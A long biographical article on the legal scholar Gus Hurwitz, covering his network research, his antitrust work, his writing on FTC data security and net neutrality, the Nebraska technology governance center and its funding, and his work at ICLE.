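# The Career of Justin "Gus" Hurwitz, Scholar of Technology Law

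## Education, the Antitrust Division and first academic posts

Justin "Gus" Hurwitz is an American legal scholar who applies economics to the regulation of technology. He is a senior fellow at the University of Pennsylvania Carey Law School and academic director of its Center for Technology, Innovation & Competition (CTIC). He also directs the law and economics programs of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank based in Portland, Oregon. He began as a computer network researcher, then worked as an antitrust lawyer for the US government before teaching.

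Hurwitz himself is probably the source of most accounts of his early career. The Federalist Society, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers, publishes one of them and notes that people usually supply their own biographies, which it does not edit. Several of the dates can be checked against conference papers, court filings and a footnote from his student days.

### Three economic approaches to law

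Law and economics is the study of how legal rules affect incentives, and of the costs and benefits that result. Transaction cost economics is the study of how the costs of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing agreements shape firms, contracts and institutions. It is part of new institutional economics, the broader study of the rules and organizations that markets depend on. Public choice economics treats politicians, regulators and voters as people who respond to their own incentives.

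Suppose a broadband company serves 10,000 homes and could upgrade its lines for $100,000. Faster video would be worth $6 to each household, or $60,000 in total, and $70,000 to the websites that sell video there. The upgrade is worth building because its benefits exceed its cost by $30,000, but the company could not recover that cost from households alone. If a law forbade it to charge websites, it would not build the upgrade. Someone trained in law and economics would count the lost $30,000 as a cost of the law and weigh it against whatever harm the law prevents, such as the company charging a website too much to operate in the town in order to favor its own video service.

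Lifting the ban would permit the fee, but the upgrade would still fail if the $70,000 consisted of $100 gains to each of 700 websites and each contract cost $150 to negotiate and police, because no website would be worth signing up. Transaction cost economics studies this kind of obstacle, and the usual remedy is an arrangement that needs fewer bargains. For example, the company could charge the one wholesale carrier that brings all 700 sites' traffic into town, and leave that carrier to recover the money from its own customers.

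Public choice economics focuses on the hearing at which a regulator decides whether to keep the ban. The broadband company and the biggest websites will hire lawyers, but a household with $6 at stake will not. An official who hopes for a later job in the industry also has a reason to listen to these companies. A big website might even support the fee if smaller competitors could not afford it. Hurwitz made a similar point about European technology rules when he told The New York Times that incumbents can very often turn rules meant to help small companies against their own rivals. ICLE's *Gus Hurwitz on Big Tech and Regulatory Capture* reproduces the remark.

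### St. John's College and Los Alamos

Hurwitz has a bachelor's degree in liberal arts from St. John's College. No source gives the year, but he had the degree by early 2004, when the author note in Hurwitz and Feng (2004), *End-to-End Performance*, listed it. According to ICLE's *Gus Hurwitz*, before law school he held undergraduate and graduate research positions at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US government laboratory in New Mexico, and interned at the Naval Research Laboratory. Many records document the Los Alamos work, but only the biographies mention the naval internship, and they don't give its dates or describe what he did.

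At Los Alamos he belonged to a research group on advanced networks under the computer scientist Wu-chun Feng. The computer science bibliography *Justin Gus Hurwitz* lists five papers from 2003 to 2005, four of them on 10-Gigabit Ethernet, then a new standard for fast network connections. In the 2004 author's note he described one of his interests as "fair utilization and optimization of finite resources", a phrase that also describes some of his later writing on telecommunications law.

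The Ethernet papers are about getting ordinary computers to keep up with the new network cards. In *Initial End-to-End Performance Evaluation of 10-Gigabit Ethernet*, Hurwitz and Feng reported more than 4 gigabits per second between inexpensive PCs. In *Optimizing 10-Gigabit Ethernet for Networks of Workstations, Clusters, and Grids*, Feng, Hurwitz and colleagues (2003) described the tuning steps. With factory settings and large packets, the machines peaked at 2.7 gigabits per second. Moving data across the computer's internal bus in bigger bursts raised the peak to 3.6. Running the operating system on one processor instead of two also helped, because the two-processor version handled the network card's signals badly. A larger receiving buffer raised the peak to 3.9. The team then cut the packets from 9,000 bytes to 8,160, so that each fit into a single 8,192-byte block of memory, and reached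 4.11. The processors were never fully busy, and the team concluded that the likely bottleneck was the movement of data inside the machine.

### The Internet2 Land Speed Record

Internet2, a US research networking consortium, ran the Land Speed Record as an open contest for sending data over long distances with the internet's standard protocols. The score was speed multiplied by distance, in bit-meters per second. The CERN Courier, the magazine of the European particle physics laboratory, described this scoring as fair because high speeds get harder to reach in proportion to distance. Carlson (2003), who chaired the judging panel, summarized the rules in *Internet2 Land Speed Record*. A run had to last at least ten minutes, cover at least 100 kilometers, pass through at least two routers and beat the old record by 10%.

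Distance matters because of how TCP, the protocol that controls most internet transfers, reacts to a lost packet. The sender halves the amount of data it has in transit, then increases it by one packet per round trip. A round trip between Sunnyvale, California, and Geneva took 180 milliseconds. Feng and colleagues calculated that at 10 gigabits per second, recovery from a single lost packet on that route would take 3 hours and 51 minutes with standard packets, and 38 minutes with large ones. To avoid losing any packets, they limited the computers' buffers to roughly the amount of data the route could hold in transit. This kept the sender just below the point where the slowest link, a 2.5-gigabit circuit across the Atlantic, would start to drop packets.

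On February 27, 2003, the team sustained 2.38 gigabits per second over 10,037 kilometers in a single stream and moved a terabyte in less than an hour. The previous single-stream record, from November 2002, was 923 megabits per second over 10,978 kilometers. Feng and colleagues put the improvement at 2.5 times, which is roughly the ratio of the speeds. The contest measured bit-meters per second, and by that measure the new record was about 23.9 quadrillion, an improvement of about 2.4 times.

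This was a large joint effort. In *Achieving Record Speed Trans-Atlantic End-to-end TCP Throughput*, a talk to network operators that June, Cottrell (2003) credited four people from Los Alamos, including Hurwitz, along with colleagues at Caltech, CERN and the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. The equipment included loaned routers with a list price above $1 million. The CERN Courier confirms the entry in the Guinness Book of Records. Some biographies, such as the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Justin “Gus” Hurwitz*, state that Hurwitz "held" the record, while ICLE accurately describes him as part of a team that held it.

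CERN (2003) still listed the team as the record holder in late June, but on October 16 Internet2 (2003) announced that Caltech and CERN had broken the record by sending 1.1 terabytes across more than 7,000 kilometers at 5.44 gigabits per second. A month later Los Alamos, Caltech and the Stanford laboratory won an award for sustained bandwidth at a supercomputing conference in Phoenix, with a peak of 23.23 gigabits per second. Their entry included computers of a type Hurwitz and Feng had been testing.

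### Law at Chicago, economics at George Mason

According to the 2004 author's note, Hurwitz planned to begin graduate study in law and computer science that fall. He earned his JD from the University of Chicago. A footnote to his first law article describes him as "JD Candidate 2007", which fits a three-year course starting in 2004. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project, he held two law and economics scholarships at Chicago, the Olin and the MVP2, and was an articles editor on the *Chicago Journal of International Law*.

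His biographies list a master's in economics from George Mason University in Virginia, always without a year, and none mentions a computer science degree. He presumably earned the master's after early 2004, since the author's note lists only his bachelor's.

The law article came out while he was still a student and addressed a dispute about the networks he had been working on. In November 2005 AT&T's chief executive, Ed Whitacre, said in an interview that companies like Google could not expect to use AT&T's lines for free. The remark set off a fight in Congress over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or favor particular traffic. Hurwitz (2006), in *Neighbor Billing and Network Neutrality*, argued that the companies were really fighting over who should pay for the infrastructure. He wrote that no complex network is neutral, because the flexible sharing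 of capacity that makes the internet cheap also makes it treat traffic unequally. In his view, access providers left unregulated might exploit market failures to shift their costs onto websites, but the ban on charging different prices that the websites wanted would shift too much of the cost away from them.

Hurwitz proposed a rule he called neighbor billing, under which a network's owner could charge only those who connect to it directly. AT&T could not bill a distant website, but it could charge a network connected to its own, which would then decide whether to pass the cost on to its customers, and so on back to the website. The rule would not require a regulator to set prices, and he expected it to get around bottlenecks in bargaining and make network owners bear most of the harm that a bad pricing scheme would do to others.

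Hurwitz conceded in the paper's abstract that the rule was not perfect. One difficulty is that it depends on neighboring networks having some bargaining power. A network with no other way to reach AT&T's subscribers would have to accept whatever AT&T charged, and the website would end up paying much as Whitacre wanted.

The footnote also thanks Debbie Minehart, an economist at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. So Hurwitz had a contact in the Division before he joined it, though there is no evidence that this got him the job.

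### The Antitrust Division, 2007–2010

Hurwitz's biographies consistently list him as a trial attorney in the Antitrust Division's Telecommunications and Media Enforcement Section from 2007 to 2010. Court filings show him there in October 2008 and October 2009. The Division enforces the laws against monopolization, harmful mergers and agreements that restrain competition. In 2008, the Department of Justice said the section investigated and litigated violations in the communications and media industries, argued for competition in them, and took part in proceedings before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting. Economists worked on all of the section's enforcement matters from start to finish. The department's current Media, Entertainment, and Communications Section covers the same industries, plus sports and gambling.

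A trial attorney at the Antitrust Division does much of the work outside a courtroom. A recent job advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, lists reviewing mergers and investigating before any complaint goes to court, as well as litigation and trials.

Hurwitz's name appears in two merger cases. On October 30, 2008, the government and seven states sued to stop Verizon from buying Alltel, a smaller mobile phone company, for about $28 billion. The Department of Justice's complaint in *United States v. Verizon Communications Inc* (2008) lists Hurwitz as one of seven attorneys from the section. The plaintiffs objected to the merger only in 94 local markets, many of them rural, where the two companies together had between 55% and 100% of subscribers.

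The plaintiffs measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every company's market share. Four companies with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent give an index of 2,600, and the government at that time treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the 94 markets, the merger would have produced figures from over 4,000 to 10,000, which is a complete monopoly. New competitors were unlikely to appear soon because they would need radio licenses and a network. The government filed the complaint and a proposed settlement on the same day. Under the settlement, the companies would sell wireless businesses in parts of 22 states.

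The second case was smaller. On October 13, 2009, the government and Louisiana sued over AT&T's $944 million purchase of Centennial Communications, and the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2009) again lists Hurwitz among the section's attorneys. The case concerned eight markets in Louisiana and Mississippi. In seven of them, the companies' combined share ranged from 51% to 89%. In the eighth, a rural part of Mississippi, AT&T and Centennial held much of the 800-megahertz spectrum, which suits thinly populated areas. Rivals with licenses at 1,900 megahertz had built networks only in the denser places and along major highways, so the plaintiffs argued that they could not offer much competition elsewhere. Hurwitz's background as a network researcher would have been useful on this point, but the filings do not record which attorney did what.

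He left in 2010. The month and the reason are not in any of the biographies.

### George Mason and the first CTIC fellowship

Hurwitz held two short academic posts between leaving the Justice Department and joining the University of Nebraska College of Law in 2013. He was first a visiting assistant professor at George Mason University's law school. *Gus Hurwitz*, a page from the National Security Institute, a center at George Mason, places the start of his academic career there, and the Federalist Society's *Justin (Gus) Hurwitz* lists the posts in the same order. Neither page gives the dates of the visit or the courses he taught.

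He then became the first research fellow of CTIC, a center for the law and policy of technology at what was then called the University of Pennsylvania Law School. The fellowship's exact dates are unknown. The SNF Paideia Program's *Justin (Gus) Hurwitz*, a page on the university's site, also describes him as the first fellow, but its wording is so close to that of his other biographies that it adds little independent evidence. The law professor Christopher Yoo was the center's founding director, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Christopher Yoo*. The founding year is uncertain, but it was probably no earlier than 2006, when Yoo was still at Vanderbilt University and planning his move to Pennsylvania, according to a Federalist Society transcript. Yoo's projects include the antitrust liability of large technology platforms, a subject close to Hurwitz's earlier government work.

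Hurwitz's *Trust and Online Interaction*, published in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in May 2013, is the publication that can be tied most closely to this period. Hurwitz wrote that researchers had designed the internet for their own use and assumed that users could mostly trust one another and would settle any abuses offline. Now it connects people with conflicting aims, some of whom mean harm. He used legal and economic theory to work out what people need before they will deal with each other through platforms they have no reason to trust.

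Much of *Trust and Online Interaction* concerns when the operators of intermediaries, the routers, servers and services that every online exchange passes through, should be liable for harm to users. Early intermediaries mostly passed data along, so they could do little damage and there was little ground for suing anyone over them. Modern ones make decisions about users' data in real time, and their operators can store or share it for private purposes, so Hurwitz thought liability had to be reconsidered.

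In a response in the law review's online edition, Kang (2013) inferred Hurwitz's theoretical position from the scholars he cited with approval. They included Ronald Coase, whose work is the starting point for the study of transaction costs, and Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, who explained when the law should let people block an intrusion and when it should only make the intruder pay. Kang answered with a simple model of trust in similar terms. Someone considering a risk online weighs the expected harm, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size, and considers what recourse they would have afterwards.

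## Nebraska, the technology center and Tech Refactored

Hurwitz taught at the University of Nebraska College of Law from 2013 to 2023. He joined as an assistant professor and still held that rank in December 2017, when he gave an interview on net neutrality for the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Q&A* (2017). He was an associate professor by September 2020 and became a full professor sometime after August 2021. For part of the decade he also worked for ICLE.

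On January 1, 2017, Hurwitz became co-director of the college's Space, Cyber, and Telecommunications Law Program alongside Matthew Schaefer, the existing director. The program was entering its second decade. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Hurwitz Named Co-Director of the Space, Cyber, and Telecommunications Law Program*, he planned to concentrate on telecommunications and cyber law, especially cybersecurity and interdisciplinary work. Richard Moberly, then interim dean, credited him with building up the curriculum in those areas.

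According to the Regulatory Transparency Project, Hurwitz also testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on video regulation, took part in roundtables at the FCC, gave a presentation to the US Army's 7th Signal Command and spoke to German and Colombian competition regulators. Senator John Thune cited his work when introducing the MOBILE NOW Act, a bill on wireless broadband. In 2021 Hurwitz published a textbook, *Cybersecurity: An Interdisciplinary Problem*, with the legal scholars Derek Bambauer, David Thaw and Charlotte Tschider.

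### The FTC's "common law" of data security

The United States has no general law on data security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, has instead relied on a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that Congress enacted in 1938. A company acts deceptively if it promises strong security and does not provide it. Even without a promise, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The statute does not mention passwords or encryption, so the FTC has had to work out how the unfairness test applies to them.

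In *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (*Iowa Law Review*, 2016), Hurwitz objected to how the FTC regulated data security. A US agency can write rules in advance, after inviting public comment, or it can bring cases one at a time and establish what the law requires through the results. The FTC chose cases, and companies settled almost all of them. In his slides for a 2015 talk, *The FTC's (un)Common Law Approach to Cybersecurity*, Hurwitz counted more than 50 deception cases and more than 50 unfairness cases. ICLE counted only "over 50" complaints and settlements altogether, so he may have counted some cases in both categories. According to ICLE's *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"*, FTC commissioner Julie Brill and a few academics described the settlements as a "common law" of data security.

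Common law is the body of rules that judges build up by deciding disputes. Hurwitz described it as a positive externality, a benefit to people outside the transaction. Two parties pay for a lawsuit because they want to win it, and everyone else gets a reasoned ruling for free. In his account, this works only if the parties bring cases that could go either way and neutral judges hear many of them.

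Settlements do not meet those conditions. The FTC writes the complaint, the company accepts an order to avoid the cost of fighting, and no judge decides whether the company broke the law. Other companies can read what the defendant promised to do, but they cannot tell which of its past failures was illegal, or whether any one of them would have been enough. Hurwitz concluded that the FTC's approach produced poor guidance. He also thought it denied companies due process, because they could not know beforehand what the law prohibited.

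He had some support from the courts. The FTC accused the Wyndham hotel group of, among other things, letting its hotels store payment card details in readable text. In 2015 the Third Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's earlier settlements were "of little use" in working out what the law specifically required. In a dispute with LabMD, a medical testing company, a federal judge in Georgia told the FTC's lawyers that the agency ought to give companies some guidance.

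Hurwitz's slides quote the Third Circuit's concessions but omit that Wyndham lost. The court held that the company was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, not of how the FTC interpreted it, and that the statute's cost-benefit test gave enough notice. This seriously weakens the due process part of his argument but not the rest, since a company can have enough notice to be sued and still not know how to secure its network.

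He proposed that the FTC treat the lack of an affirmative data security policy as an unfair practice in itself. A company would at least know whether it had a policy. He thought most companies wanted to protect their data but did not know how, so the aim should be to teach them rather than punish them. But a company could comply by writing a document that nobody follows. In the slides he preferred requiring companies to carry cybersecurity insurance or giving them strong incentives to buy it. Insurers see losses at many companies, so they can learn which precautions work, and they have a financial reason to tell their customers.

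The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog are the best-known defenders of the settlements. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) pointed out that companies look to the settlements for guidance, whatever their formal status. According to a summary by Semendyai (2016), they went further in a later article and argued that the settlements work like common law and give fair notice. If lawyers read the settlements and advise their clients accordingly, much of the public benefit that Hurwitz thought was missing does exist. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, was still studying the FTC's cases to identify the security standards in them.

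How much the lack of notice matters depends on the case. Bambauer (2021), Hurwitz's textbook co-author, argued that regulators should start with plainly bad failures, such as the password "solarwinds123" at the software company SolarWinds. No company needs a rule to know that this password, or "micros", is unsafe. LabMD's case was closer. An FTC administrative judge found no likely injury to consumers, but the commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016, as the appeals court recounted in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. In 2018 the court threw out the FTC's order because its demand for reasonable security was too vague to enforce. The ruling concerned the wording of an order, not settlements, but Hurwitz had complained of the same kind of vagueness. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2020) still found the FTC's guidance thin and suggested that companies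 comment on proposed settlements to make the agency explain itself.

### Net neutrality at the FCC and in court

Hurwitz had been writing about net neutrality since his student article on neighbor billing. In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's rules on the subject, and that May the FCC proposed new ones. Hurwitz filed comments on July 18. Routers normally treat all packets alike and deliver each as well as they can, and he wrote that this may waste much of a network's capacity. Streaming video might need priority to travel efficiently, but doing so might slow other traffic. If so, he thought it could be "commercially reasonable" for video companies to pay extra to compensate for the harm to other users.

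The FCC went the other way in its Open Internet Order of 2015, which banned internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from selling priority. The Order also reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, which brought it under a stricter part of the law originally written for telephone companies. However, the FCC (2015) did not apply the bans to the points where networks connect to each other. It left payments there to negotiation and offered to hear complaints case by case. This was fairly close to Hurwitz's 2006 proposal that networks should bill only their direct neighbors. The Regulatory Transparency Project's biography lists a citation of his work in the Order but does not give the subject, so the citation is not evidence that the FCC took anything from that proposal.

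In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (2016), two judges upheld the Order and Judge Stephen Williams dissented in part. Williams complained that the FCC cared about innovation by websites but ignored innovation by the companies that carry their traffic. He quoted Hurwitz's comments to make that point, then generalized from them.

Suppose a full link is carrying a video call and an overnight backup. A half-second delay ruins the call but doesn't affect the backup. If the provider treats both alike, the call suffers. If it gives the call priority for free, the company that makes the calling software benefits, partly by making other users' service worse, and has less reason to make its software use less capacity. Williams thought that charging for priority solved both problems. He compared it to express mail and fast trains, for which the US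 government charges extra without obvious harm to people who use the ordinary service.

Williams added that Hurwitz "may have been mistakenly operating on the belief" that the FCC would allow commercially reasonable practices. This is a little unfair, because the FCC's May 2014 proposal contained that standard and only the final Order dropped it. A bigger limitation is that the quoted passage is full of "may" and "if". Hurwitz was describing something engineers might find to be true, and Williams used it to show that the FCC had failed to answer a reasonable argument, which is easier than showing that the argument is right. The passage also does not address the main fear behind the ban, that a provider could let its ordinary service get worse to sell the better one.

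Hurwitz, an academic whom a judge cited in this case, was also an advocate in it. According to a University of Nebraska–Lincoln faculty newsletter, he was the primary co-author of the *Amicus Curiae Brief of International Center for Law & Economics* (2015), which asked the court on behalf of ICLE and ten academics to overturn the Order. In 2017 he wrote in The Washington Post that the rules were "pure rent seeking" by websites and content companies, as quoted in ICLE's *Gus Hurwitz on Net Neutrality*. Rent seeking is the public choice term for profiting from government favors instead of from a better product.

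The FCC rescinded the Order in 2018 and proposed to bring its rules back in 2023, when Hurwitz had just left Nebraska. In *Comments of Christopher Yoo and Gus Hurwitz to FCC*, Yoo and Hurwitz objected mainly to the reclassification of broadband. By law, telecommunications means carrying information between points that the user chooses, without changing it. They argued that internet providers do more than this. For example, providers run domain name servers, which look up a website's numerical address when someone types its name. The FCC considered this part of managing the network. Yoo and Hurwitz answered that at least 20% of users get the service from someone else, such as Google, so the network can evidently run without the provider's servers.

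The figure can also support the FCC's position, because if customers can easily replace their provider's name servers, the service they pay for looks more like plain transmission. The FCC adopted the rules in 2024. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals struck them down in January 2025, ruling that broadband is an information service, as Yoo and Hurwitz had argued.

### The Nebraska Governance and Technology Center

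The university's Board of Regents and the state's Coordinating Commission for Postsecondary Education approved the Nebraska Governance and Technology Center in February 2020. The center launched its first programs that September, with Hurwitz as founding director. The College of Law housed it, in partnership with the colleges of business, engineering, and journalism and mass communications.

Magilton (2020), in *University launches innovative center to study how technology is governed*, reported Hurwitz's reason for the center. The law developed over centuries around technologies that changed slowly because the natural world limited what they could do. Programmable technologies change quickly, and he thought human imagination was now their main limit. A car maker needs years to redesign an engine, for instance, but it can use a software update to change its cars' braking overnight. A regulator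 used to approving engines may not see the update until the cars are already running it.

The FTC's data security cases fit this description well, since the agency was applying a phrase from 1938 to computer networks. But they also count somewhat against it, because the phrase was broad enough for the FTC to act without a new law. In the Iowa article, Hurwitz objected to how the agency had used this freedom, not to a lack of power under the law.

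The choice of partners followed from his understanding of how products come to market. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Center Focuses on Technology Governance* (2021), he called law, business and engineering "three legs of a stool". In his view, engineers often do not talk to entrepreneurs and so leave out safety controls. Entrepreneurs do not ask lawyers about obstacles ahead, and lawyers get involved after the product is on sale, when a bad design is expensive to fix. The journalism college joined because journalists explain new technology to the public.

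In its first year and a half, the center held workshops and lectures, ran a fellowship program and started a technology governance curriculum that included courses in cyberlaw, media and intellectual property. It also funded research by Nebraska faculty on artificial intelligence, social media, and agricultural land and water use. The gap in internet access between rural and urban areas was an early priority.

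Most of the money came from three donors. The Menard family, which owns a chain of home improvement stores in the Midwest, gave $3.5 million. Magilton reported that the gift would run for five years, while the Charles Koch Foundation's *New center at University of Nebraska will explore the changing relationship* (2020) said four. The Koch Foundation gave $1.3 million. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, gave $250,000 out of $1.7 million divided among 20 technology policy projects, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Nebraska Governance and Technology Center receives $250,000 from Knight Foundation* (2020). This was almost three times the average award. In Nebraska Public Media's *UNL Receives Grant to Study Technology and Democracy* (2020), a Knight official said Nebraska's application was a clear standout.

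Of this $5.05 million, the Menard family provided about 69% and Koch 26%. Koch gave first. Magilton dated the start of preliminary planning to the Koch gift, and the Lincoln Journal Star was already calling it a "Koch-funded center" in a headline dated February 22, 2020, according to the National Security Institute's list of Hurwitz's press appearances. The Menard gift arrived in August, and Hurwitz's title became Menard Director. The Koch foundation's published grants also include one to a Menard Family Center for Democracy at Miami University in Ohio.

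### Koch grants and academic freedom

The industrialist Charles Koch is one of the largest funders of libertarian causes in the United States, and his foundation's gifts to universities have caused disputes for years. The most serious complaint was about hiring. Under the original terms of a 2008 gift to Florida State University, an outside advisory board approved by the foundation could veto faculty candidates, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Koch donation riles up U. academic senate* (2017).

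Later arguments were more about how the foundation paid. In 2017, it promised the University of Utah $10 million for an economics institute, to be paid in annual installments until 2024. The university had to apply for each installment, and the foundation could refuse. Nearly 200 faculty and staff signed a letter of concern by the chair of political science, who argued that this gave the donor control even without a say in hiring. The business dean said the agreement kept the foundation out of faculty hiring, and that if the foundation tried to endanger academic freedom, the school would cover the institute's faculty salaries, between $300,000 and $500,000. Law professor Paul Cassell added that most foundations have an agenda. A similar gift to the University of Kentucky went ahead without the endorsement of its academic senate.

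Secrecy made all this worse. A background paper for the University of Kentucky Senate (2016) quoted a 2011 memo by an interim dean of faculties at another university, who warned that a gift agreement became "invisible" to faculty governance once the donor and the department had agreed on it. In 2018, after a controversy over its agreement with George Mason University, the foundation announced that it would publish its multi-year contracts (The Atlantic, *Here's How Colleges Are Spending Money From the Koch Foundation*, 2018). The campaign group UnKoch My Campus (2022) still argued that the gifts violated academic freedom.

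The Nebraska grant came after this change, and its contract is public on the Charles Koch Foundation's *Major Grant Agreements* page, which removes one of the older objections. The announcements say that the donors' money would create professorships, bring in visiting scholars, and pay for conferences and research. They do not say who picks the professors or whether the foundation can stop paying from one year to the next, the terms people fought over elsewhere. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Grant Agreement* (2021), a template for such contracts, opens with a section on promoting academic freedom. The template is a year newer than the Nebraska grant, and such a general commitment would not prevent the foundation from paying in installments, as it did at Utah.

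Hurwitz's opinions are weak evidence of whether the money had any influence, since a donor who already liked his views would have had no need to change them. He was skeptical of net neutrality rules in 2006 and of the FTC's methods by 2015, well before the grant. If the money had an effect, it was more likely on which scholars had a center to run and which subjects other Nebraska faculty could get funding to research.

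### Tech Refactored

The center's first project was a podcast, *Tech Refactored*, which began in fall 2020. Hurwitz hosted the show and James Fleege produced it. The title refers to refactoring, which means reorganizing a program's code without changing what it does. Many of the first episodes presented research the center had funded on rural internet access and agricultural technology, and others featured experts from around the country.

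By August 2021 Tech Refactored was a weekly show covering a wider range of subjects, including school over Zoom, the regulation of radio spectrum and the failure of the Texas power grid, which had left millions of people without electricity that February. These subjects suited a center that wanted lawyers, engineers and business people to talk to one another. A power grid can fail because equipment freezes, but also because of how the market pays companies to prepare for cold weather and what regulators require of them.

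Hurwitz had experience with podcasting. The National Security Institute lists frequent appearances on the law firm Steptoe's *Cyberlaw Podcast*, starting in 2018. One of the earliest, that March, featured Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had just published a report on malicious uses of AI.

Hurwitz left Nebraska in 2023. The Nebraska Governance and Technology Center's *Tech Refactored* page still lists him as the center's director and the podcast's host, which suggests the show did not continue for long with another host.

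## The International Center for Law & Economics and arguments on antitrust and AI

ICLE is a nonprofit research center that promotes law and economics in public policy. Geoffrey Manne founded it and is still its president. According to ICLE's *About Us*, it works with more than eighty academic affiliates, takes no government grants and does no contract research. It takes sides in policy disputes by filing comments with agencies and briefs in court, as it did on net neutrality.

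ICLE says its money comes from "affiliated institutions, industry partners, and individuals". It does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. *Under Antitrust Pressure, Amazon Taps Bork Legacy* (2023), a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, named Amazon, Google and Meta as donors. Google's 2025 list of the policy groups it supports most, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes ICLE under its legal name, International Policy Network, but gives no amounts. The list also includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, so being on it doesn't show that a group adopts Google's positions. Still, these companies had a lot at stake in the subjects ICLE covers. In 2023 the FTC was suing Amazon, and Manne had accused the agency's chair, Lina Khan, of a "vendetta against tech".

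### Directing the law and economics programs

ICLE announced Hurwitz's appointment in an undated post, *Professor Gus Hurwitz Joins ICLE as Director of Law & Economics Programs*. The post describes him as an assistant professor and co-director of Nebraska's space and cyber law program, which places the appointment between January 2017 and September 2020. He had long been an ICLE affiliate, and ICLE still listed him as director in November 2026.

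The director helps set ICLE's research agenda and tries to spread law and economics among newer legal scholars. Much of this work is done through the affiliates, who serve renewable three-year terms. They can get research assistants, travel money and grants. In return, ICLE hopes that each will attend an event, share new work or join a project about once a year, an exchange that *ICLE's Academic Affiliates* (2025) sums up as "Every quid comes with a quo." In 2025 ICLE's project grants were typically $10,000 to $50,000, for subjects such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act and employers' power over wages. ICLE also runs workshops on economists such as Ronald Coase and Armen Alchian, and advises affiliates on turning research into short articles for general readers.

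Hurwitz and Manne wrote an academic article on the Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950, which amended merger law. The act's sponsors talked about protecting small businesses, but Hurwitz and Manne concluded that it only closed a well-known loophole. In October 2025, before the article came out and readers could check the research, Hurwitz used this finding in an essay answering an FTC commissioner who wanted stronger enforcement. The essay appeared in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, and ICLE then republished it on its own site as "popular media".

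He also writes for newspapers. The National Security Institute lists a Wall Street Journal article from July 2023 called "Antitrust Regulation by Intimidation".

### Antitrust as a scalpel

Hurwitz explained his view of antitrust in *Gus Hurwitz on Technology and the Law*, an interview with Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix (2023). For about 40 years, enforcers and courts had mainly asked whether a company's conduct raised prices or reduced output. Khan and other "Neo-Brandeisians", named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, also wanted to use antitrust against the wider economic and political power of large companies.

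Hurwitz called antitrust law "a scalpel" for a narrow set of economic problems. He accepted that people might want things it does not provide, such as a market where small companies can survive. If a supermarket chain sells a week's groceries for $90 and an independent shop has to charge $100, antitrust law will usually favor the chain, because its customers save $10. A town might still prefer to keep the shop. Hurwitz favored pursuing that goal through some other law, because using antitrust for it would distort the rules that keep prices low.

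This depends on the other law existing. In the same interview, he predicted that if Khan lost cases and asked Congress for new powers, Congress would refuse. His advice could easily leave someone worried about small shops with nothing.

Hurwitz called Khan's FTC a "train wreck" and said this was sad because the agency had been functional and bipartisan for a generation. He had some sympathy for Khan's complaint that the government took too few antitrust cases to court, which left lawyers relying on "folk knowledge" about what the law meant. But he expected her to bring big cases and lose them, and each loss could reduce the agency's authority.

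### The ban on noncompete agreements

Hurwitz's main example was the FTC's plan to ban noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining or starting a competing business after they leave. The agency proposed the ban in January 2023 and adopted it in 2024.

In ProMarket that May, law professors Masur and Posner made the case for banning noncompetes. The FTC estimated that noncompetes bound about 30 million people, a fifth of the workforce, and that a ban would raise wages by more than $250 billion a year. Most of the studies the agency cited found that noncompetes lowered wages, raised prices or discouraged new companies. State laws had not solved the problem, since even in California, which already banned noncompetes, employers put them in contracts and used them to frighten workers into staying.

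The usual defense of noncompetes is that they encourage training. A company that spends $20,000 training a technician loses the money if a competitor hires the technician a month later. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted the economist Tyler Cowen's warning that without noncompetes, companies would share less information with new workers. Masur and Posner answered that a contract can require the technician to repay the $20,000, and that trade secret law already protects confidential information. ICLE instead criticized the evidence, pointing out that the FTC had cited only one study of the effect on consumer prices, and that study was about physicians.

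In the 2023 interview, Hurwitz said he thought some noncompetes were almost certainly harmful, some were useful, and many were just "kind of weird". He objected to the FTC banning them all. Most states had laws on noncompetes, and the federal government already had a Department of Labor and a National Labor Relations Board. He warned that if the FTC overreached, Congress or the courts might tell it to stay out of the area altogether, leaving it unable to bring a narrower case against a noncompete that did real damage.

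The legal dispute was about whether the FTC could make such a rule. The FTC Act of 1914 prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and a separate section lets the agency "make rules and regulations" to carry out the Act. Masur and Posner thought these provisions plainly gave the FTC the authority. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit had relied on the same section to uphold a rule that gas stations must post octane ratings. Congress amended the Act two years later without removing that power.

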